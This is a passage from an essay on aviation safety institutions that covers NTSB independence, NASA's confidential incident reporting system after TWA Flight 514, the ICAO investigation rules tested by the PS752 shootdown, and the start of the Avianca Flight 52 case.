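If the NTSB could issue orders itself, it would have to judge its own orders after the next crash, the conflict that had troubled the Department of Commerce in 1935 and the CAB after it. A regulator must also consider whether a change is practical, what it will cost and whether it might create a new danger. The NTSB could recommend floor vents without first proving that anyone could build them. This freedom lets an investigator state a danger early and plainly, but it also means that somebody else should check the proposal before it becomes law.

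A recommendation also creates a public record. The NTSB published its letter on the day of issue, and Shaffer had to answer in writing. After the Paris crash, anyone could compare what the board had asked for with what the FAA had done.

The drawback of an independent investigator is that the regulator can decline its recommendations. According to Time, the NTSB reported in 1974 that only about half the design changes it recommended ever became airworthiness directives. That figure alone does not show how often the FAA was wrong to refuse, or how many airlines made the changes anyway. With the DC-10, though, the FAA neither ordered the recommended changes nor made sure that the voluntary ones reached every aircraft.

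A binding order leaves much less room for this. In November 2025, the FAA barred MD-11s from flying after an engine and its mounting came off one during take-off. Airlines had to inspect each aircraft and make any necessary corrections before it could fly again (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*).

### The NTSB leaves the Department of Transportation

From 1967 the law described the NTSB as independent, but the board relied on the Department of Transportation for administration while investigating accidents that might involve the FAA, which was part of the same department. Congress ended this arrangement with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which is Title III of the *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975). The Act became law on 3 January 1975, and the NTSB became a separate agency on 1 April.

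The evidence that the DC-10 led to the Act is mostly timing. In March 1974, nine months before the Act became law, a Senate subcommittee held two days of hearings on the aircraft, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight hearings on DC-10 aircraft* (1974). But the wider law dealt largely with other things. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223* (1974), a memo advising President Gerald Ford to sign it, lists hazardous materials and railway safety before the NTSB. Congress's stated reason for the separation was that the board had to investigate accidents in kinds of transport that other agencies regulated, and to keep those agencies' work under review. That reason fits the DC-10 case but would have applied without it.

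The evidence for political interference is weaker. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* describes the early board as susceptible to political manipulation but gives no example. Susceptibility is a reason to separate an investigator from a government department, but it does not show that anyone had interfered.

The DC-10 case is an awkward argument for separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. While still inside the department, the NTSB found the cause, published the right recommendations within weeks and later criticised the FAA in writing. The failure came afterwards, when the FAA had to decide whether to require the changes, and the Act that made the NTSB independent left that decision with the FAA.

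Similar delays therefore remained possible. On 24 February 1989, a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 after take-off from Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. According to the FAA, the NTSB found that Boeing and the FAA had contributed to the accident by failing to act in time after a door opened in a similar way on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. The FAA reviewed the cargo doors of other airliners already in service only after the Honolulu accident and another involving a DC-9 cargo door three weeks later.

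## TWA Flight 514 and confidential incident reporting

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a near miss on the approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Hardly anyone outside United heard about it, whereas both the NTSB and the FAA had known what was wrong with the DC-10's cargo door after the near miss at Windsor. On 1 December, six weeks after the United near miss, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

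### A clearance with two meanings

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) is the fullest account of the crash. Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there, and the captain diverted to Dulles. The approach to runway 12 at Dulles used radio beacons that gave pilots their direction and distance but no guidance on height. Pilots relied on a printed chart and the controller for height guidance.

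At 11:04 a.m. the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, in cloud, about 44 nautical miles from the airport. The controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet, the altitude at which the final approach began, and the first officer started the descent at once.

The chart's plan, a view from above, gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on the route from the Front Royal beacon to Round Hill, a point about 18 miles from the airport. The profile, a view from the side, gave 1,800 feet but covered only the last six miles, so it left out the hills. The NTSB thought the crew had paid most attention to the profile, which looked like a guide to height.

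About three minutes into the descent, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure. He discussed it with the other two pilots and decided it did not apply, because he was not on the route from Front Royal and the controller had cleared him for the approach. Nobody asked the controller. In turbulence the aircraft sank slightly below 1,800 feet, and it hit the western slope of Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet. The first warning from the radio altimeter came seven seconds before impact.

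The captain's reading was wrong, but it reflected how controllers had often worked since the arrival of radar. They had sent aircraft below the heights on pilots' charts, using a separate set of safe minimum heights that pilots did not have. Pilots came to expect controllers to mention any limit they needed. But the Dulles controller believed the pilots of Flight 514 were doing their own navigation, which made them responsible for avoiding the hills. His view depended on whether the flight counted as a "radar arrival", a term that the controllers' manual did not define. FAA witnesses told the inquiry that pilots did not need to know which services they were receiving.

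The NTSB's five members disagreed about the cause. Three blamed the crew's decision to descend, which they traced to unclear air traffic procedures. The other two thought the existing rules had plainly required the controller to state a minimum altitude. All five held that the chart should have made the crew hesitate. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of another airliner had received a similar clearance and asked what altitude was safe. The controller told him and offered a radar-guided approach, and the pilot landed normally.

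### Who knew beforehand

In January 1974, United started a programme that let its pilots report safety problems to the company anonymously and without risking punishment. In October, a crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles from Dulles and had realised their mistake only after landing, when they looked at the chart again. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* does.

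United showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly, so the company saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It did send its own pilots a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. There was no system for sharing such notices with other airlines.

Some FAA staff had heard about the near miss, though accounts of the crash tend to leave this out. United's representative contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the aircraft on radar if they had time. Flight 514 received its clearance at 44 miles. It lost 5,200 feet in less than 20 miles, so if it had started down at 30 miles and descended at the same rate, it would have crossed Mount Weather at more than 5,000 feet.

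FAA headquarters had received warnings years earlier. The US Air Force questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote that clearances without a stated altitude were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness to resolve the issue among the causes of the crash.

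A national reporting system would therefore have addressed only part of the failure, because the FAA had already received the general warning and had not pursued it. It lacked a first-hand account from a crew that had misunderstood the clearance and nearly died, which would have been harder to dismiss as a dispute about wording. After the crash, the agency required controllers to state minimum altitudes in such clearances and ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems.

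### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

A crew that descends too early has usually broken a rule, and the FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate for that. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said people didn't report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a reporting system that gave immunity.

The FAA set up an incident reporting program before the NTSB had finished its report on Flight 514. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) invited anyone to report incidents that happened after 30 April 1975. The table compares the program's terms with those of the system that replaced it.

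| | FAA scheme of 1975 | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA headquarters | NASA |
| Deadline for protection | 5 days | 10 days |
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved | The person who files |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | No protection for 5 years |
| Anonymity | On written request, as far as the law allowed | Automatic, except for crimes and accidents |

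The FAA's first scheme was more generous on penalties than the later system. William Reynard, who directed the later system, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation still distrusted the first scheme because they had misgivings about a regulator collecting such sensitive information. A pilot who used the FAA's form had to believe that the agency's safety staff would keep a confession from its enforcement staff, and that no law would force them to hand it over.

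The FAA asked the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to take over. NASA was a research agency with no power to punish anyone, and its scientists wanted data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for it. A contractor does most of the work under an agreement that also covers a similar system for railways, and that NASA values at up to about $38.4 million over five years.

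### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, online or by post. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53%, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 3% each. These figures come from NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), which gives a total of over 2.3 million reports since 1976. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

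The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. The reporter can prove to the FAA that they filed on time, and NASA has no list of names to give anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

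Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions before they return the strip. They then remove everything that could identify a person or company, enter the account in a public database and destroy the original.

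Analysts may not check a story with anyone else. Reynard explains that the system has neither the mandate nor the money to investigate.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. It issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones. NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes extracts from reports in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that anyone can read. A warning like United's could now reach pilots at every airline.

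In 2023, for example, ASRS learned that pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the holding pattern at Gipper, a radio beacon in airspace that the Chicago control centre manages. A holding pattern is the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while they wait. NASA sent out a For Your Information notice. The FAA's chart office confirmed the error, said it was telling the Chicago centre, and promised corrected charts by 5 October. As with Flight 514, pilots and controllers had different ideas of where an aircraft would go, but this time the FAA heard about the problem before anyone was killed.

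NASA cannot order such a correction. Billings, one of the system's founders, recorded in 1976 that NASA sent 130 alert bulletins in the system's first quarter and received 108 replies, and that in 70 cases the recipient was taking action. Some alerts lead to modest changes. In 2023, Los Angeles airport replied to one that its markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

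### Does immunity let offenders off?

ASRS offers two protections, which people often confuse. The first is that the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, as evidence against anybody. A federal regulation has guaranteed this since 1979. The second applies when the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, for example from radar. It may still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

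- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she learned of it or should have.

The allowance for late discovery dates from 2011. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that before then, the FAA's first call often came several weeks after the flight, when it was too late to file.

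Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the NTSB, with names included, and informs the FAA of both.

These limits answer much of the objection that immunity lets offenders escape punishment. Filing a report does not protect a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule. A pilot who breaks one by mistake keeps flying, but DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* notes that the finding of a violation stays on file. That finding also removes the protection for five years, so the waiver cannot excuse a series of careless errors.

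The FAA also loses very little from the ban on using reports as evidence. Without the ban, most people would not confess, and the agency would have neither the evidence nor the safety information.

The waiver of penalties is harder to defend. Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace, a controller sees it on radar, and the pilot files a report to avoid a suspension. The FAA already knows about the violation, so the public may gain little from waiving the penalty. The FAA acknowledges that some people file to reduce their blame, though it thinks this is becoming less common.

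Reynard thought that a reporting system might conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but that it needed the ban on using reports as evidence. Pilots and airlines had not specifically asked for the waiver in 1975. The FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a controversy, and Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme. Reporting continued after the change, and intake grew from an early average of about 400 reports a month to 8,841 a month by 2023.

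### What the reports taught about crews

Investigators can usually establish what a crew did before a crash, but they have more trouble establishing why, and even pilots who survive may fear a lawsuit. People who report a near miss have less to fear. Reynard found that more than 70% of ASRS reports described human error, and that most people who filed reports were frank about their own errors.

Researchers at NASA looked for patterns across many such accounts. In *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, Cheaney and Billings describe a method borrowed from the study of disease, in which analysts break each report down into events and contributing factors. ASRS analysts also code recovery factors, the reasons an event ended as an incident rather than an accident, for which wreckage seldom provides evidence.

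This research contributed to crew resource management, a way of training crews to use all the information and people available to them. Captains learn to invite doubts, and junior pilots learn to state theirs plainly and repeat them if necessary. On Flight 514, for example, all three pilots had access to the chart, and the captain had noticed the safe height on it, but they settled among themselves whether they could descend below it when a short radio call would have answered the question.

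NASA describes ASRS as key to developing this training around 1979. That is NASA's judgement of its own programme, and crashes also played a part. In December 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The NTSB then urged airlines to train captains to involve their crews, and to train other crew members to be more assertive.

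Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. ASRS research had already covered cockpit distraction. More recently, NASA says, the reports helped change the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which describes what that pilot does.

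### Reports that the law requires

Filing a report with NASA does not remove any legal duty to report elsewhere. Under the NTSB's rules, an aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or a mid-air collision. After an accident, the operator must also send a written report within ten days. The list is short, and most of the events on it are hard to hide. It does not include descending too early and narrowly missing a mountain, so United would not have had to report its near miss to the NTSB.

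The European Union requires much more. Its Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, obliges pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report a long list of events that may pose a significant risk, including many that cause no damage. They have 72 hours to report, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the original report and final results, in principle, within three months. The regulation also requires voluntary reporting systems for events outside the list.

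People who are required to report their own mistakes need some protection when they do. The regulation bases this protection on "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, though gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of their reports, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them. This restriction on governments is subject to national criminal law, so prosecutors may still be able to act.

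The American waiver is broader in one respect, since it can spare a pilot a penalty even when the FAA learned of the violation from radar. The European system has the advantage that it sets deadlines for analysis. United investigated its near miss in 1974 but decided on its own that the FAA needed no recommendation. The European rules would require an airline in that position to send its analysis to the authority.

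Reynard argued that compulsory systems collect more reports but less detailed ones, because people who have to report may write only what the form requires. He ran a voluntary system, so he was hardly neutral, but the two methods do suit different purposes. A legal duty to report makes it more likely that an authority hears of every engine fire, while a pilot who reports voluntarily is more likely to explain that he misread a chart because he was tired.

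Another weakness of airlines' own programmes is that companies may suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor, according to *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002. Many airlines now forward their reports to NASA.

### Why the number of reports is not a measure of danger

Between 1976 and 2023, monthly reports to ASRS rose about 22-fold, while the risk of dying on a flight fell steeply. Reports rose because more people flew, more of them knew about the system, and filing became easier. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell from 107,879 to 65,656.

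Filing is voluntary, so the reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. Airline pilots may file far more readily than mechanics, and one dramatic event may produce several reports while a common hazard produces none. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends. It adds that honest accounts can be wrong, since flight recorders show that senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. A single report can still establish that a hazard deserves attention, because others can check what it describes, for example by comparing two charts that it says differ.

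A recent crash shows how hard it is to judge reports before an accident. On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing both pilots. A controller had cleared the truck to cross. Ellis and Hicken (2026), in *Please do something*, found at least a dozen ASRS reports of hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. In one, from the summer of 2025, a captain wrote that controllers were "pushing the line". According to CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls* (2026), another aircraft had crossed his runway about ten seconds before he landed.

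CBS News also counted at least 122 ASRS reports of conflicts on the ground at LaGuardia since 2000, at least 17 of them involving ground vehicles. The FAA's official database of runway incursions listed at least 132 incidents there, 17 of them involving vehicles. Some events appeared in only one of the two sources. In 2001 a pilot taking off from the runway where the 2026 crash happened estimated he had cleared a snowplough by 50 to 75 feet.

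The 122 reports span a quarter of a century, or about five a year, at one of the busiest airports in the country, and pilots file similar complaints about many others. The reports therefore look like clearer warnings after the collision than they would have before it. The total is neither a complete count nor a rate per flight, so it can't be used to judge whether LaGuardia was more dangerous than other airports. But the FAA could have investigated the captain's report without that comparison, because it described a specific conflict on a specific runway.

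## Flight PS752 and the rules for investigating a crash across borders

A crash often involves several countries. The DC-10 that crashed outside Paris in 1974 was built by an American company and flown by a Turkish airline, and a French commission investigated it. The Chicago Convention puts the country where an aircraft crashes in charge of the investigation. This usually works well, because that country has the wreckage and many of the witnesses, and it seldom has much to hide. But the same rule put Iran in charge of investigating the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which an Iranian air defence unit shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board.

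### How ICAO makes a standard

Under the treaty, printed as the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), member states promise to keep their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards for them to follow. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the Convention's 19 annexes. A new standard or recommended practice typically takes about two years to develop.

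A proposal may begin with a recommendation in an accident report. Experts from governments and industry then work on it in panels and working groups, as ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, nineteen specialists whom the Council appoints from states' nominees. The commission advises the Council on whether to adopt it. The Assembly of all 193 members elects the Council's 36 states every three years, and adoption requires two thirds of the Council, or 24 votes.

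Every member state can then object, and not responding in effect counts as agreement. The standard takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all members (currently 97 states) register disapproval.

An individual state can also opt out of a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. If ICAO amends an existing standard, the state has sixty days to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other states about the difference. Recommended practices are weaker than standards because states promise only to try to follow them. The guidance printed alongside them creates no duty.

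ICAO cannot fine a state that ignores a standard, but other states can refuse to recognise its certificates for aircraft and pilots if it issued them under rules less strict than ICAO's minimum. They may therefore bar its airliners. The Convention attaches no such penalty to a poor accident investigation, because investigating a crash doesn't require a certificate. A state can take a dispute about the Convention to ICAO's Council, but that is a slow way to remedy a weak report.

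The Convention also applies only to civil aircraft, not to "state aircraft", meaning those in military, customs or police service. When governments write rules for these aircraft, they promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones.

### Who takes part in an investigation

Article 26 of the Convention requires a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and someone dies or is seriously injured. The state must let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and must share the findings with that country. Annex 13 contains more detailed rules for investigations. A few days after adopting the annex in April 1951, the Council confirmed that states could file differences to anything in it except these basic duties, according to ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024).

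The state in charge must quickly notify the other states with a direct connection to the aircraft. It must guard the wreckage and photograph or record any evidence that might disappear. The notified states may ask it to leave everything in place until their investigators have seen it. After the PS752 crash, the roles were as follows.

| State | Connection to the flight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Place of the crash | Leads the investigation |
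| Ukraine | Registry and airline | Accredited representative |
| United States | Design and manufacture of the aircraft | Accredited representative |
| France | Design and manufacture of the engines | Accredited representative |
| Canada, Sweden, UK, Germany | Citizens killed | Expert |

An accredited representative takes part in the investigation, with advisers. An expert may only visit the site, see the facts that the lead state releases, and receive the final report.

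A shootdown counts as an accident under Annex 13, and the annex's ban on apportioning blame applies to it. The definition excludes injuries that other people inflict, but severe damage to the aircraft is enough by itself. A familiar reason for the ban is that people who fear blame stay silent. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), the final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AAIB), adds that removing the person who made a mistake leaves in place the conditions that led to it.

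Since 2016 a standard has also required each state to set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The lead state may keep its preliminary report confidential. If it has not published a final report within twelve months, it should issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

### The shootdown

About four hours before PS752 took off, Iran fired missiles at Al Asad, an air base in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for a US drone strike that had killed a top Iranian commander. Iran's air defences were on alert for a counterattack. The government removed traffic from some western routes but kept most of its airspace open. At about 4 a.m., the military told civil controllers that no flight could start its engines until the air defence network had identified and cleared it.

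The air defence coordination centre cleared PS752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, about twenty minutes before a unit of the same air defence network fired on it. *PS752 Accident Investigation*, a factual report published by the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran in July 2020, attributes the attack to four errors.

The unit had recently moved, and its crew failed to realign its system with north, so every bearing on the display was 107 degrees too high. At 06:13:56 the airliner was approaching from a bearing of 143 degrees, to the south-east, but the display showed it at 250 degrees, in the south-west. To the operator, it looked like a low-flying intruder heading for Tehran.

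At 06:14:21 the missile operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He judged the target to be a threat and fired a missile twenty seconds later, although the procedures forbade firing without an order from the centre. The 737 was on its planned path and was transmitting its position normally.

The first warhead exploded near the aircraft about fifteen seconds later. The three people in the cockpit survived the blast and kept trying to manage the flight. The operator saw that his target was still moving and fired again, though the second missile probably did no damage. The aircraft caught fire and hit the ground at 06:18. According to the Civil Aviation Organization, the attack would not have happened if any of the four errors had been avoided: the misalignment, the lost message, the mistaken identification and the decision to fire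 without an order.

### What Iran published

For three days, Iran denied shooting down the aircraft, according to the Associated Press' *Iran’s final report on Ukraine jet crash blames human error* (2021). The armed forces admitted it on 11 January. The investigators had found signs of an explosion and were still considering a technical fault, dangerous cargo, sabotage and a missile. On the evening of 10 January, hours before the public found out, they learned that the aircraft had been shot down.

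The board published two preliminary reports that month and the factual report in July. It released its flight recorder findings on 23 August, according to *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, a case page kept by Canada's Transportation Safety Board. The final report appeared on 17 March 2021, two months after the twelve-month target.

The board named the missiles as the cause and listed one other contributing factor, that the measures for protecting civil flights had failed because of an unforeseen error. It had collected evidence about the military side, but it limited its root causes and recommendations to civil aviation and its dealings with the military. It left the conduct of the air defence unit to Iran's military courts.

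The board found that planners had assessed the danger to airliners at three levels of alert (normal, heightened and open conflict) but had not allowed for the change from one level to the next, when people already on shift must adapt to new conditions. It suggested treating this period of extra danger as lasting longer than a working shift, which means it was probably not over when PS752 took off.

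The board then asked the same planners to repeat their assessment with the information gathered since the crash, and they again concluded that it had been safe to let the flight leave. The board had found that the original assessment did not match the real conditions, and the second attempt gives little reason to think the planners had corrected this. Their answer is not absurd in itself, since a sound decision can have a terrible result through bad luck.

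The board also found that Iran issued no notices to pilots about its airspace changes until after the crash. The agency managing the airspace had regarded such notices as a tool for directing traffic, and there was little traffic at the time. The board urged states to publish these notices promptly, because an airline that sees an unexpected restriction may reconsider its flight even if its own route is open.

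The board also asked ICAO to create a system for reporting incidents in which armed forces nearly fire on an airliner. Armed forces rarely disclose these incidents, so the aviation industry learns about the danger only from crashes. The case for the Aviation Safety Reporting System was similar. The board made other recommendations, including some on subjects as far removed from the missiles as the antenna connections of emergency beacons, but it addressed none to Iran's armed forces. It reported only that the armed forces had told the board their corrective measures were adequate.

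### The objections from Canada and Ukraine

Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. Kathy Fox, who chaired the TSB, and its director of air investigations, Natacha Van Themsche, gave their assessment the day after the final report came out. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called Iran's account of the misalignment plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They listed what was missing:

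- how the misalignment happened, and what the crew should have done to check it;
- the operator's training and experience;
- why communication with the command centre failed;
- how senior officers supervised units in the field;
- what the armed forces had changed since.

Without the last of these, other countries could not judge whether flying over Iran had become safer. Fox and Van Themsche thought the board had partly explained why the airspace stayed open and why airlines kept flying. Eight other aircraft left Tehran that morning before PS752.

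A forensic team working for the Canadian government was harsher about the airspace. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, it said the decision to keep the airspace over Tehran open was flawed and far below international standards, and it faulted Iran for not addressing information that the risk was much higher than Iran had claimed.

Ukraine rejected the final report, calling it "a cynical attempt to hide" the true causes (AFP, *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces*, 2021). Ukraine's foreign minister also called it "selective" and "deceitful", according to IranWire.

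The stronger complaint about the four errors is that outsiders had no way to check them. Neither Canada nor Ukraine showed that the errors were invented. The board did verify some of its findings, but through a reconstruction run by Iran's judicial system, in which the authorities placed air defence equipment in similar positions and flew similar flights past it. The board was also part of the Civil Aviation Organization, whose president had appointed the investigator in charge. Fox and Van Themsche pointed out that ICAO required more independence than the board had.

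The rules offer little to a country whose people have died in a crash, as Canada's position shows. Iran let two TSB investigators spend six days in Tehran and gave Canada more access than the rules entitle an expert to. But it never granted Canada's requests for an accredited representative, so the TSB could not listen to the cockpit recording or work directly with the flight data. The TSB saw the draft of the final report only because Ukraine brought it in as a technical adviser in February 2021.

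### Was the military outside the investigation's scope?

The board maintained that military activities were outside the scope of an Annex 13 investigation. The TSB disagreed, and the text of the annex supports the TSB. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events and conditions that led to an accident, and makes no exception for military ones. The aircraft that crashed was civil, so the Convention's exclusion of state aircraft does not settle the question.

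Iran has a better argument in Article 26, which requires a state to follow ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit". Iranian law sends errors by military personnel to military courts. That could explain why the board did not judge the operator's guilt, which Annex 13 forbids anyway, but not why it made no recommendation about aligning radars or losing contact with a command centre. A safety board can recommend a better alignment check without accusing anyone of a crime, just as the NTSB could recommend a better cargo door lock without taking legal action against McDonnell Douglas.

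The board deserves some credit for inviting ICAO to observe and for publishing a sequence of errors that embarrassed its own country's armed forces. It also noted that the forces behind earlier shootdowns had not openly admitted their part, whereas Iran's had done so within days. This comparison is fair but limited, and the board had an interest in making it.

### The amendment of March 2026

Canada argued in a working paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly that Annex 13 works well in most cases but not when the investigating state may have helped bring down the aircraft. Most European states and several others supported the paper. Whatever the investigating state does in such a case can look like an attempt to escape responsibility or shift it elsewhere, and other countries may then ignore its safety recommendations, even good ones. Canada added that many states had yet to carry out the existing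 rules, with compliance on accident investigation averaging 57% in ICAO's audits, the lowest of any area.

ICAO's Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026. In its announcement, ICAO linked the change to recent accidents involving suspected acts of unlawful interference. In some cases, states had ended their investigations or handed them to other organisations, and the final reports were late or never published. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028, which gives states time to change their laws.

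ICAO announced that the "new global standards" would ensure that conflicts of interest do not halt or compromise investigations, but the part on conflicts of interest is guidance that lists steps a state may take. The Council also clarified the duty to give investigators unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The table compares the main measures with what Iran did after the crash.

| Measure | Status | Iran's conduct after PS752 |
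|---|---|---|
| Delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body | Optional | Kept the investigation |
| Invite ICAO or other states to observe | Optional | Invited ICAO |
| Publish timely, verified facts | Optional | Denied the attack for three days, then published several reports |
| Give investigators unrestricted access to evidence | Required | Investigators reported having the access they needed |

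On this comparison, the amendment would probably have changed little. Iran could have delegated the investigation under the old rules, as Ukraine did when it let the Dutch Safety Board investigate the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over its territory in 2014. Iran did invite ICAO, and ICAO's representative received the draft report, but Canada and Ukraine did not trust the result. The right to evidence belongs to the investigating authority, so it would have helped Iran's board rather than Canada's. Access to evidence also does not oblige a board to analyse or publish what it finds.

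The amendment may do more in other cases. A government whose police or security service has taken over the wreckage will find it harder to argue that Annex 13 allows this. A government that wants foreign countries to believe its findings has a list of ways to earn their trust, and one that refuses all of them will have to explain why. But these pressures affect only a state's reputation, and Iran kept control of the investigation in 2020 despite a good deal of such pressure.

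Forcing a state to give up an investigation would be difficult under the present treaty. Article 26 gives the inquiry to the state where the aircraft crashed, and no annex may contradict it. Amending the Convention requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and ratification by at least two thirds of all member states, or 129. The amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so the state most likely to face such a conflict could decline to ratify.

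Another leader of the investigation would also have needed Iran's help, because Iran had the misaligned system, the unit's records and the operator. Ukraine had some stake in the findings too, since neither its regulator nor its airline had restricted the flight after Iran's missile attack became public. An investigator from a country with no stake in the case could have avoided both conflicts of interest, and could have recommended changes to the Iranian armed forces that Iran's own board did not propose, but would still have depended on those forces for most of the evidence.

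## Avianca Flight 52 and the auditing of national regulators

On 25 January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The Chicago Convention already let the United States bar airlines certified below ICAO's minimum standards, but the FAA had no regular way to find out whether a foreign government enforced those standards. ICAO did not inspect its members' regulators.

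### Seventy-seven minutes of holding

The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). Avianca Flight 52 was flying from Bogotá to John F. Kennedy Airport by way of Medellín. Bad weather had slowed arrivals in New York, and controllers put the flight in a holding pattern three times, for a total of 77 minutes.

Near the end of the third wait, a controller told the crew to expect another twenty minutes. The first officer, who made all the radio calls, answered that he thought they needed "priority". He said they could hold for about five minutes and no longer had the fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. A second controller, who was arranging the flight's approach, missed the remark about Boston and passed on only the five-minute limit.

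At 9:23 p.m. the captain abandoned his first approach after the aircraft sank too low in shifting winds. He told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer told the tower they were running out of fuel, but he never used the word "emergency", even after two engines had stopped. When the next controller asked if they had enough fuel for a circuit of about 15 miles, he replied, "I guess so". The other engines stopped, and the aircraft came down about 16 miles from the airport.

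The NTSB found that the controllers had responded properly to a request for priority and had not understood there was an emergency. It blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for failing to declare an emergency. It also criticised the lack of standard terms for low fuel and the FAA's management of traffic into the airport. One board member, Jim Burnett, voted against the report because he thought it dealt inadequately with poor service from controllers.

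Some of the other faults were the kind a regulator might find by inspecting an airline. When the flight left Medellín, Boston's forecast did not meet the criteria for an alternate airport. The flight plan used out-of-date wind data and the wrong weight. The evacuation slides would not have worked, because they lacked the bars that attach them to the cabin floor. After take-off, the crew had no contact with the airline's dispatcher, who could have warned them about the weather.

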